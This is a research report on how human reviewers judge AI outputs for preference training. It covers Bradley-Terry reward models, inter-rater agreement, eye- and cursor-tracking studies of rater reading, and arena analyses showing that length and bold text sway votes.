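# What human reviewers attend to when they judge AI outputs

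## What reviewers are asked to judge and how their attention is measured

In this report, "reviewers" are people who judge text written by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Developers pay reviewers to compare a model's answers and use the comparisons as training material. Researchers pay them to count the model's mistakes, and translation agencies employ linguists to correct machine drafts before customers see them.

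An AI output can be good or bad on several dimensions at once, such as layout, tone and accuracy. Reviewers don't have time to examine every dimension with equal care, and how they divide their effort affects later models, because developers train those models on the reviewers' verdicts.

### Preferences, labels and edits

A preference rater sees two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, or gives each an overall score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Nvidia, contains about 40,000 such comparisons from more than 6,400 people. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and explained their rating in a sentence or two. Under the guidelines, they were encouraged to check facts online but were not allowed to use an LLM.

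Annotators label specific properties or errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers answer yes or no for each of ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format, repetition and factual mistakes. In other projects, annotators label smaller pieces of text, down to individual claims that a person can check as true or false.

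In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a companion dataset for which one group of people wrote feedback on each response and a separate group of editors rewrote the response to match the feedback. Early on, some editors ignored the feedback and fixed whatever they thought needed fixing. Those edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because deleting is less work than writing.

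A preference reduces an entire response to one number. Even a separate score for factual correctness doesn't show where the mistake is, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a response can run to thousands of words. A label on a sentence gives the location, and an edit also gives a replacement. But when an editor leaves a sentence unchanged, the result doesn't show whether the editor checked it or skimmed past it.

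### How preferences train a reward model

Developers mostly want human preferences for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three steps. First, people compare responses. Developers then train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the LLM so that its responses score well on the reward model, which replaces the human reviewers from then on. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming, developers can reward correct answers directly. Nobody has a program that checks whether a story is engaging, which is one reason Wang and colleagues give for still collecting human preferences.

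The reward model is often itself a language model. Developers take one that has already learned from a large body of text, remove its final output layer and attach a component that produces a single number, the reward. To connect that number to a rater's choice they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has reward rA and response B has reward rB, then

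P(A beats B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

Suppose rA is 2 and rB is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rA) gives the equivalent form in *Users as Annotators* (2025), 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))). Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes explicit that we can therefore learn differences in reward from comparisons, but not an absolute level. Two responses full of errors can have rewards anywhere on the scale, provided the gap between them fits the raters' choices.

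Training penalises the reward model for bad predictions. With the rewards above, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln(0.27), about 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the total penalty over all comparisons. If raters choose A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln 3, about 1.1.

The formula does not include the rater's reason for a choice. If one rater chooses A for its neat headings and another chooses it because B gave a wrong date, both choices raise A's reward by the same amount. The reward model learns to predict whatever raters respond to, and the instructions given to raters affect it only by changing their choices.

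### What each dimension costs to judge

Format takes almost no effort to judge, since a reviewer sees a bulleted list or a bold heading before reading a word. Tone takes some reading, though a paragraph is usually enough. Length, bold text, lists and a confident tone are all surface features, which are properties a reviewer can perceive without checking anything. Reading a claim more carefully does not show whether it is true, so a reviewer who does not already know the answer has to look it up outside the text.

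Hosking and colleagues also say that a refusal is easy to spot, while checking facts takes much more effort. Their pay rates reflected this effort, at 30 pence for overall scores on a pair of responses and 60 pence for error labels on a pair.

"A human checked this claim" can describe very different amounts of work. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read the question and the full response, inspected candidate evidence, and recorded the web address and passage behind each judgment, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. The human annotators in *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of false claims, went through roughly 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. That is enough time to read a claim and compare it with something the annotator already knows or has open, but probably not enough to find a source and write down where it is.

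At $7.50 a claim, checking a response with ten claims costs $75. If every response in *HelpSteer3-Preference* held ten claims, checking both responses in all 40,000 pairs at that rate would cost about $6 million. It is unsurprising, then, that raters of preference data are mostly encouraged to check facts without being given a budget for it.

### Reading measures, weights and detection rates

Researchers can measure three distinct things to learn what reviewers attend to, and these are easy to confuse.

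A reading measure is a number calculated from eye or mouse movements. Eye trackers record fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in a word, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list the usual measures for each word: the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations and the total time spent on the word. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper method that works over the internet, blurring the text so that raters had to move the cursor over words to reveal them. Word coverage is the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds. It stays well below 100% even for a careful reader, because readers pass quickly over words like "the". The researchers also counted how often raters moved between the prompt and the two responses, and recorded whether raters went back to a part they had left. All of these measures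 describe where a reviewer looked, not how the reviewer interpreted the words.

A weight is how much a difference on one dimension changes the verdict, other things equal. Researchers estimate it from many verdicts, usually with a regression. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, one group of people gave responses overall scores from 1 to 5, and a different group marked errors in the same responses. The researchers then related the scores to the errors. Each weight is the expected drop in the overall score when a given type of error is present. Refusal had the largest weight, and factual errors had a much smaller one.

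That small number could mean that reviewers noticed the factual errors and forgave them, or that they never noticed them, and the regression cannot separate the two. Harmful content had a weight of zero, but fewer than 1% of the responses contained any, so the zero is poor evidence that people do not mind it.

A detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. To calculate it, researchers need to know which errors are present, either because experts have searched for them or because the researchers inserted them, in which case they are called planted errors. Researchers also need to count false alarms, since a reviewer who marks every sentence as wrong would find every error.

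A rater can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. Suppose she compares two answers. The first is 300 words long, roughly the average in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and has clear headings and a short list, but two of its ten claims are false. The second is a plain block of text in which every claim is correct. She reads the first answer from beginning to end, prefers it, and notices neither error. Her reading measures look excellent, but her detection rate is zero out of two. Her single verdict is also not enough to estimate how much weight she gives to any quality of an answer. She may care about headings more than truth, or she may care a great deal about truth and not know that anything was false.

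A second rater, given the same pair, might skim less than half of the well-formatted answer but happen to know that one of its dates is wrong. He finds one of the two errors and still prefers that answer. He read less than the first rater and found more, but the reward model receives identical data from both because they chose the same answer.

Overall accuracy can't replace the detection rate here, because someone who marks all ten claims as true without reading them scores 80% but catches neither of the two false ones.

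### Why raters can agree and all be wrong

Most projects do not know the right answers in advance, so they cannot report a detection rate and instead report agreement between reviewers. The raw percentage of matching judgments is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of a text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which some 200 belong to the rare category annotators are looking for. If two annotators each mark 200 items and have none in common, they still agree on 98% of the text.

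Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through a case in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items as 0 or 1. They match on six, so Do is 0.4. They used fourteen 0s and six 1s in total, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ about 44% of the time, so De is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which means that their agreement on six of ten items is barely better than chance.

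Computational linguists conventionally treat alpha values above 0.8 as reliable, but preference raters usually fall well short. de Langis and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single person's grade on a five-point scale was 0.571, and two people comparing the same responses picked the same winner 72.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure related to alpha, of 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but they calculated it after removing outlying ratings and the pairs on which raters disagreed strongly.

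Even high agreement would not show that the labels are correct, and Artstein treats reliability as necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Two raters who always choose the longer response will agree on every pair and get an alpha of 1, whatever the responses contain. Raters can agree because they share a shortcut as easily as because they share knowledge, and when a dimension takes a lot of effort to check, the shared shortcut is to assume that a plausible claim is true.

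Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on factual errors at 0.64, which they describe as good. They used Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that tends to be higher than alpha when errors are rare. In a separate experiment in the same study, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses. The researchers labelled a subset themselves, more carefully, and found factual errors in 20.3%. This comparison does not match individual errors, so it does not give an exact detection rate, but the gap is hard to explain unless the crowdworkers missed most of the errors.

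In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) examined what lay behind agreement between annotators. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers judged chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section. Pairs of annotators gave the same judgment 85% of the time, though alpha was only about 0.15. All the annotators saw at least one claim in 1,741 sections, and they agreed unanimously on whether there was an error in 77% of those. They unanimously found an error in only six sections.

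Cecil and Freedman then had an LLM search for errors and sent 834 sections to fresh judges, nearly all of them sections where the annotators had disagreed with one another or with the LLM. In 70% of the first-round judgments on these sections, the annotator had passed something that a medical expert called an error, while in under 3% the annotator had marked an error that the expert rejected. The sections were chosen because something looked suspicious, so the 70% does not apply to chatbot answers in general, but the imbalance is still striking. When two experts judged the same section, they agreed only 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.05, so even the number of errors present, on which any detection rate depends, is partly a matter of judgment.

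Some projects go further and use agreement to decide which ratings to keep. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings of each pair and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. Their inspection of early feedback for the companion dataset suggested that outliers tend to be mistaken, which is plausible when the rater misread the prompt. But the procedure can also discard the rating of someone who made a time-consuming check that the others skipped. Suppose four raters give a pair −2 because they prefer a well-formatted answer that contains two false claims, and a fifth looks up the claims and gives +2. The procedure discards the fifth rating. If there were only two other raters instead of four, it would discard the pair.

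## What eye tracking and mouse tracking show about how raters read

A preference dataset records which response a rater chose, but not how much of each response the rater read before choosing. Four research groups have recorded eye or cursor movements while people judged AI outputs. The two that looked at where in a response people read both found that people pay more attention to the beginning than the end. The evidence conflicts on whether people read good answers faster or slower than bad ones.

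### How researchers record reading

Between fixations, a reader's eyes make jumps called saccades, during which they take in almost nothing. Most saccades go forward, but some go back to text the reader has already passed. Difficult text tends to produce longer fixations and more backward saccades.

A word's total reading time includes later visits to it. If a rater looks at a date for 250 milliseconds, reads on, and then returns to it for another 400, the first fixation lasts 250 milliseconds and the total reading time is 650.

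Eye trackers require a laboratory visit and a separate calibration for each person. Even after calibration, the recorded position tends to drift up or down, so software can assign a fixation to the wrong line. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues corrected for this by moving a fixation back to the previous line if it seemed to change lines while continuing to the right.

The blurred-text method of de Langis and colleagues needs only a mouse and a web browser. The page records when the cursor enters and leaves each character, and the researchers add up the times for each word. They discard very short stops and those longer than four seconds, when the reader was probably distracted. They decided against webcams, which they considered too poorly calibrated for the small eye movements of reading. Earlier psychological research had found that cursor traces capture word skipping and backward movements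 about as well as an eye tracker, though mostly with texts of a sentence or two.

Some pilot participants complained that the method slowed them down. Blurring also keeps raters from taking in a page at a glance, which is how people normally notice headings and lists, so it is probably a poor way to study attention to format.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, used a laboratory eye tracker. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams, which are less precise, so that they could study people at their own computers, and they also tracked the mouse. The last column of the table matters for interpreting the results because two of the groups mainly compared the reading data with verdicts other people had given earlier.

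| Study | Readers | Material | Recording | Verdicts compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | 300 crowdworkers | 1,000 pairs, about 136 words per response | Cursor over blurred text | The readers' own |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 people with at least a master's degree | 360 pairs, about 58 words per response | Laboratory eye tracker | Labels from the original dataset |
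| He and colleagues | 38 students | 39 texts, about 65 words each | Laboratory eye tracker | Mostly labels from the original dataset |
| Chang and colleagues | 59 crowdworkers | 1,336 questions, 695 of them answered by two chatbots | Webcam and mouse | The readers' own |

### The end of a response gets less attention

De Langis and colleagues built the PreferRead dataset using pairs of chatbot responses from a public collection released in 2022. Three raters judged each pair, and each rater received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. Raters were instructed to read the dialogue and both responses carefully and choose the more helpful response.

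On average, raters' cursors rested on 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the responses. Some skipping is normal, but raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response and skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected, where they skipped about 22 words, compared with 16 in the chosen one. (These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping than word coverage does, because 55% coverage leaves about 60 words of an average response untouched.) The researchers' explanation is that raters often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it.

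Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their IFLLM dataset, which they collected in a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. Workers picked Wikipedia topics that the researchers expected them to have heard of but not to know well, and asked at least three questions about each. The chatbots, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, were newer than those in the other three studies. A program used the webcam image to estimate, about ten times a second, which character the worker was looking at.

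Here too, workers gave the early part of a response more attention than the rest. They soon reached the end of a short response and reread it, but with a long one they lingered in the early part and advanced slowly. When two responses appeared side by side, workers looked most at the opening words of the right one, but on the left they looked most at the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few. They also read the left response faster. These are averages over very different people, some of whom read steadily to the end while others barely read the response.

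Webcams estimate gaze only roughly, so the details about particular lines are less reliable than the general finding that attention was concentrated near the top. That general finding is fairly convincing because the blurred-text experiment produced the same result with a different instrument and different texts.

Raters should therefore be less likely to read a false claim in the last paragraph than the same claim in the first. Neither group counted errors, so it is unknown how much this lowers the detection rate. In PreferRead, two raters who agreed about a pair had covered 58% of the words on average, and two who disagreed had covered 57%. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm rating quality. This is a weak test, because raters who all stop before a false claim near the end can agree and all miss it. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that raters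 may miss relevant information by skimming, and suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response.

### Re-reading and agreement

Raters often re-read. De Langis and colleagues counted a section as re-read if a rater left it for another section and then returned, ignoring visits of less than a second. By this definition, raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the rejected response in 25.4%. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the response they chose.

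The researchers suggest that this last visit is a final check before submitting. It could also be the moment of decision, since the recording does not show when a rater made up their mind. If it is a check, raters are checking the right response, because training will reward any error they miss in the one they chose.

How often raters re-read had no relation to how similar the two responses were, which the researchers measured with a language model.

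Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often than those who disagreed. Looping, in which a rater goes back and forth between the two responses, occurred in about 18% of trials and was more common among raters who disagreed. Looping necessarily involves re-reading, so "re-reading" covers at least two behaviours: glancing back once at a favoured answer, which may reflect confidence, and switching repeatedly between answers, which may reflect indecision.

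Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. They moved between sections an average of 2.56 times per trial, compared with 2.42. (Reading the prompt and then each response once takes two moves.) These differences are statistically reliable but small, at about 7% in reading time per word and one extra move every seven trials.

De Langis and colleagues propose flagging abnormally fast readings as potentially low in quality and repeated re-reading as potentially low in confidence. But average patterns are weak evidence about any single rating. A difficult pair could cause both the re-reading and the disagreement, and filtering out re-reading would then remove the hard cases. It would also remove raters who re-read because they are careful, a possibility the researchers list.

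### Whether people read better answers faster

If good answers are easier to read, reading time might indicate quality without anyone having to state a preference. The two laboratory studies tested this idea and got inconsistent results.

For the dataset OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues divided 360 prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three readers. Readers saw and rated the two responses to a prompt one at a time, then chose between them. Each reader judged 30 prompts and could skip the other 15 if they felt they lacked the background knowledge. This is a sensible rule for collecting good judgments, but it also let readers avoid the topics on which they would have had the most trouble recognising a false claim.

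Raters spent more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones. The effect size was 0.20, meaning the average difference within a pair was a fifth of the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, raters spent longer per word on the rejected response in about 58 of every 100 pairs, where 50 would mean no tendency. Their first fixations were also slightly longer on rejected responses, and they made slightly more fixations per word.

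The researchers kept the "rejected" labels from the original dataset, in which other people had ranked the responses, so a reader whose eyes were tracked may well have preferred the response labeled "rejected." The result therefore describes how people read texts that others liked less, and isn't direct evidence of what happens while someone decides.

Some of the effect probably has nothing to do with judging. The same group ran the responses through a program that predicts reading times from text alone, trained on recordings of people reading ordinary sentences. Although the program had no information about preferences, its predictions were also higher for rejected responses, by 0.12 for total reading time and by 0.22 for the first fixation, slightly more than the 0.18 for first fixation in the human recordings. Unusual words could slow down any reader, whether or not they are comparing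 answers. But wording may not explain everything. On the smaller set of responses with unanimous human annotations, the human effect on total reading time rose to 0.26, while the program's predictions no longer differed significantly. Length also complicates the comparison, because the preferred responses were much longer, and readers who speed up in a long text spend less time on each word.

The GREAT dataset by He and colleagues uses short answers from MT-Bench, a public collection of chatbot answers with human preference labels. It excludes math and code and includes only texts that fit on one screen. The student raters, none of them native English speakers, read two texts one after the other and then had 30 seconds to rate them. They took an average of 21 seconds to read each text, and about 44% of their saccades (quick eye movements) went backward.

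For single measures, the researchers predicted that better texts would have less dwelling time per pixel, because they would be easier to read, and less total fixation time. They also predicted more backward saccades, which they took as a sign of deeper engagement. As in OASST-ETC, "better" mostly meant better according to the original labels, although the students' own ratings matched those labels 80% of the time.

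The results are the calculated chances that the original raters preferred a text, from the low end to the high end of each measure.

| Measure | Predicted for better texts | Found for better texts | Chance that raters preferred the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per pixel | Less | More | Rises from 7% to 74% |
| Backward saccades | More | More | Rises from 28% to 79% |
| Total fixation time | Less | Less | Falls from 68% to 30% |

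The first prediction failed, but He and colleagues report that the result supports it, arguing that longer looking shows greater engagement. If fast reading is a sign of fluency and slow reading is a sign of engagement, no result could have counted against the prediction.

Better texts also got more time per pixel but less total fixation time, which is odd. Differences in how much of the screen the texts covered could explain this, but the regressions for the eye measures do not include text length. Length may also affect the comparison measure, negative log-likelihood, which indicates how improbable a text is under a language model. The researchers' formula adds up the values for every word, so longer texts generally score higher. They interpret the measure's positive relation with quality as a taste for novel or informative content.

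Together, the three eye measures explained about 10% of the variation in the labels. Negative log-likelihood alone explained 6%, and combining it with the eye measures explained 12%.

Slower reading goes with worse answers in OASST-ETC and, when measured per pixel, with better answers in GREAT. In Chang and colleagues' study, workers tended to spend more total time on the response they preferred. These findings need not all contradict one another. Suppose a rater reads 90 words of a good answer at 300 milliseconds per word, then reads 60 words of a bad one at 350 milliseconds per word and gives up. The rater spent more time per word on the bad answer but less time in total, 21 seconds compared with 27. Still, reading time is a poor guide to what a rater thought of an answer, because the direction of the relationship depends on whether one divides the time by words, by pixels or not at all.

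### Predicting choices from gaze and cursor

Gaze data may help predict a choice even if nobody can say what a particular look means. Chang and colleagues tested this on the 695 comparisons in which workers chose between two responses. Models that used only the text of the question and responses predicted the worker's choice correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to how rarely good chatbots make errors that are obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic.

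They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on measures such as how far a worker had read into each response and how long they had spent on it. Its accuracy was 64% with the 50 most useful measures, 61% without the mouse data, and 63% without the gaze data. Workers were more likely to prefer a response the further they read into it, although the effect levelled off at both extremes.

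The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 measures by training a forest on all 695 comparisons, including those they later used for testing. When they used every measure, the result was 61%, which is the safer figure. Compared with 55%, 61% is about 36 more correct predictions and 64% is about 60 more.

Another reason for caution is that some of the measures cover the whole session, including the time the worker spent entering the preference. A cursor trace from that period may reflect the act of choosing more than the reading that led to it.

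How well the mouse data works also depends on the interface. Workers had to move the cursor into a long response to scroll it, so the cursor followed their gaze closely there. For short responses the two were only weakly related, and the forest relied more on gaze. Cursor movement over unblurred text therefore partly reflects scrolling, whereas raters in PreferRead had to point at each word to read it.

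Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour preferred responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4.1 mini graded the results on a ten-point scale. Preferences predicted from text improved the average grade by 0.12 points. Preferences predicted with mouse data but no gaze data improved it by 0.35, and adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy. The workers' actual choices gave a gain of only 0.11. This may be partly because the predictions included confidence levels that the training could use, whereas the workers' choices did not.

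In GREAT, gaze measures also helped a small reward model predict the students' ratings. On the pairs for which students had a strong preference, about 30% of the data, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.9%. When He and colleagues trained on all the pairs, including weak preferences and ties, accuracy over the full set rose only from 50.5% to 51.7%.

Most other attempts to add gaze to reward models use no recordings of raters. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, ran each response through a program that predicts reading times and gave the predictions to the reward model with the text. In the best configurations for one base model, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on a set of crowdsourced conversations and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2, a more recent dataset with ratings for helpfulness and four other attributes. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing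 RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, also used predicted gaze and found that training needed fewer steps to reach the same or slightly better performance.

The newest version of this approach accounts for the fact that readers see more than the word they are fixating. In English, they pick up information from three or four letters to the left of the fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each predicted reading time over neighbouring tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. A token d places away gets a share proportional to

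exp(−d² / (2σ²)),

with one value of σ for the left and another for the right. Training set both values, and in the best-performing configuration they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. Relative to the fixated token, the next token to the right then gets a weight of 0.96 and the previous one 0.46. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, although the values of σ varied widely between training runs.

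These gains may be useful to developers, but they provide little evidence about raters. Predicted gaze is calculated from the response, so it would be identical for a rater who studied every word and one who read nothing. Any benefit to the reward model must come from patterns in how other people read other texts, or from the added components that process the predictions. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, did use real recordings alongside artificial ones when they added a gaze term to DPO. However, they tested whether a model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, not whether it could predict a choice between two answers.

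### What a long look can mean

One trial in PreferRead shows how hard it is to interpret a long look. The user had asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed into a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater focused on that remark, then chose the response that contained it.

The rater may have found the claim funny, doubted it but decided that the rest of the answer made up for it, or needed time to work out what the sentence meant. All three would leave the same cursor trace. The aggregate measures are also ambiguous. De Langis and colleagues note that low word coverage can come from careless reading or from an easy decision.

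Missing fixations are ambiguous too. Readers take in letters to the right of where they are looking, so they can read a short word without fixating it. In OASST-ETC, readers didn't fixate about half of the words, but they may still have read those words. A long stretch without fixations at the end of a response is much better evidence that a reader missed something than a single skipped word in the middle.

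Fact-checking is even harder to see in these data, because a rater can catch a false claim without looking at it for long. A rater who looks up the claim does so outside the response, and one who already knows the right answer may need only an ordinary glance.

Gaze data do not yet show how raters divide their attention between style and fact. None of the four groups labelled which words belonged to checkable claims, and none compared true claims with planted errors. Chang and colleagues came closest to studying style separately, by randomly telling the chatbots to answer in bullet points. Information about this instruction did not improve their predictions, but they broke down gaze patterns by length and screen position, not by format. Raters in PreferRead also gave a reason for each choice, with "more accurate" as one option. The researchers tested whether giving the same reason was associated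 with agreement and found a relation just short of statistical significance, but they did not compare how raters who cited accuracy had read the responses.

An experiment could test this fairly directly. Researchers could randomly assign raters to read versions of a response that are identical except for one date, which is correct in one version, wrong in another, and correct but bold in a third. Comparing how long raters look at the date would show whether an error or a change in format attracts more attention. Asking them to mark mistakes would show whether those who looked longer also found the error. Equipment is not an obstacle, since Lopez-Cardona and colleagues mention a 2023 eye-tracking dataset that other researchers designed for work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up.

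## How much length, formatting and wording sway the verdict

A rater can look at a bold heading for a long time and then ignore it when choosing, so researchers use large collections of votes to estimate how much weight raters give each feature of an answer. Most of these votes come from arenas, websites where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena operators rank models by these votes, so they want to know how much of a model's success comes from long answers and bold text.

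### Adding surface features to the regression

An arena ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula too, but with a strength β for each model in place of a reward for each response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the operators of Chatbot Arena added surface features to this formula:

P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and each Δ is the difference between the two responses on one feature, such as the number of bold phrases in A's response minus the number in B's. Researchers usually divide each Δ by its standard deviation across all votes, so that a Δ of 1 is a typical gap for any feature. Each γ is the weight of one feature. Researchers fit all the βs and γs to the recorded votes at once.

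If model A writes long answers and wins often, length may or may not be the reason. The regression can partly separate the effect of length from A's other strengths because answer length varies from prompt to prompt. Votes on prompts where A wrote the shorter answer show how it does without its usual length advantage. The new βA estimates how strong A would be against opponents whose answers matched its own on every measured feature.

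Weights are easier to understand as odds. Increasing Δ by 1 multiplies the odds of winning by exp(γ). In one estimate from a French arena, γ for bold text is about 0.104, and exp(0.104) is 1.11, so the odds rise by 11%. In an otherwise even match, the response with more bold text then has odds of 1.11 to 1. Its probability of winning is 1.11 / (1.11 + 1), or 52.6%, which is about 26 extra votes in every thousand. With a gap of two standard deviations, the odds are 1.11 × 1.11, or 1.23 to 1, and the probability is 55.2%.

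In the 2024 votes, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had a weight of about 0.03 or less. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS divided each difference between two responses by their total, so 20 extra tokens counted for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The models in that ranking are now obsolete, but later arenas have adopted the method.

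### Bold text, length and vocabulary in French votes

The most detailed estimates come from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes with a clear winner, covering 116 models. They reconstructed the text on screen at each vote, because some conversations continued afterwards.

The table shows how much the odds of winning change for a gap of one standard deviation, after accounting for which models wrote the responses. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically significant.

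| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | (+1.7%) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | (+0.8%) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Most of the formatting estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A response with many bold phrases is usually long and has headers and lists too. If a regression includes only bold text, its estimate for bold also reflects the effects of those other features. Adding them to the regression reduces this overlap, and the estimate for lists falls nearly to zero. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes, but that does not explain the decline, because the estimate for bold on the smaller set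 is 20.4% before the researchers add length and language. Even the 11% estimate is not the effect of making a phrase bold in an otherwise unchanged answer, because responses also differ in ways that nobody measured.

Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the text. A window with 40 different words has a value of 0.8. The measure is nearly unrelated to length, which may be why its estimate is among the most stable. It is unclear whether voters are responding to better writing or to more specific terms and less padding. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words to exclude most names, the estimate fell only to 13.3%.

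Length matters most when answers are short. Among shorter answers, a one-standard-deviation gap in length raises the odds that reviewers prefer the longer one by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. We would expect roughly this pattern if reviewers want a complete answer and stop caring about extra text once they have it.

Bold text matters much less after a longer exchange. A formatting-only regression gives 30.1% for bold when visitors vote after a single prompt, and 7.4% when they vote after two or more. Perhaps visitors rely less on appearance once they have seen a model follow instructions and respond to corrections. But the visitors who choose to continue may have different tasks or read more carefully from the start.

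Length appears to matter more in raw win rates. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which uses votes from its own chat application, a response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. But 2,000 tokens is nearly three times the length of a typical Compar:IA response, and the raw rates don't account for which model wrote which response.

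Tone also predicts votes. Arena used a language model to classify the tone of responses on Chatbot Arena and found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. Those users got what they asked for, so rewarding the tone was not a bias. (Whether a confident tone makes errors harder to find is a question about detection, which these votes cannot answer.)

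Small weights can still move a model far up or down a ranking when many models are close in strength. Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th on Compar:IA. Controlling for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

### Raters who value factuality and reward length

Most arena visitors never say what they want from an answer in general, but participants in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, rated the importance of several qualities in AI responses from 0 to 100 before chatting. They then held up to seven conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what 1,396 participants said they valued with the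 scores they gave to 29,347 responses.

Participants gave "factual and informative" responses an average importance of 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. Yet length, which did not appear in the survey, had the strongest relation to their scores. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after accounting for the model, position on the screen and eleven other text features. Scores were 3.69 points higher for similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, and 1.93 points higher for lists and headings. They were 2.14 points lower for refusals and disclaimers.

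These responses were short, with a median of 57 words, so extra length often meant a third or fourth sentence. Scores within a conversation typically spanned 52 points. Length had a consistent influence but did not usually decide the winner by itself.

Chen and colleagues use the lens model, a psychological account of judgment from the 1950s, to describe how people can value facts but reward length. In this model, people use cues to infer a quality they cannot observe directly. For example, a rater reading a paragraph about an unfamiliar tax rule cannot tell whether it is true, but she can see that it is long, fluent and full of figures. A cue is related to both the actual quality and the rater's judgment, and relying on it works well only if the two relationships are similar. Using length to judge factuality is therefore misleading unless longer answers contain proportionately fewer errors.

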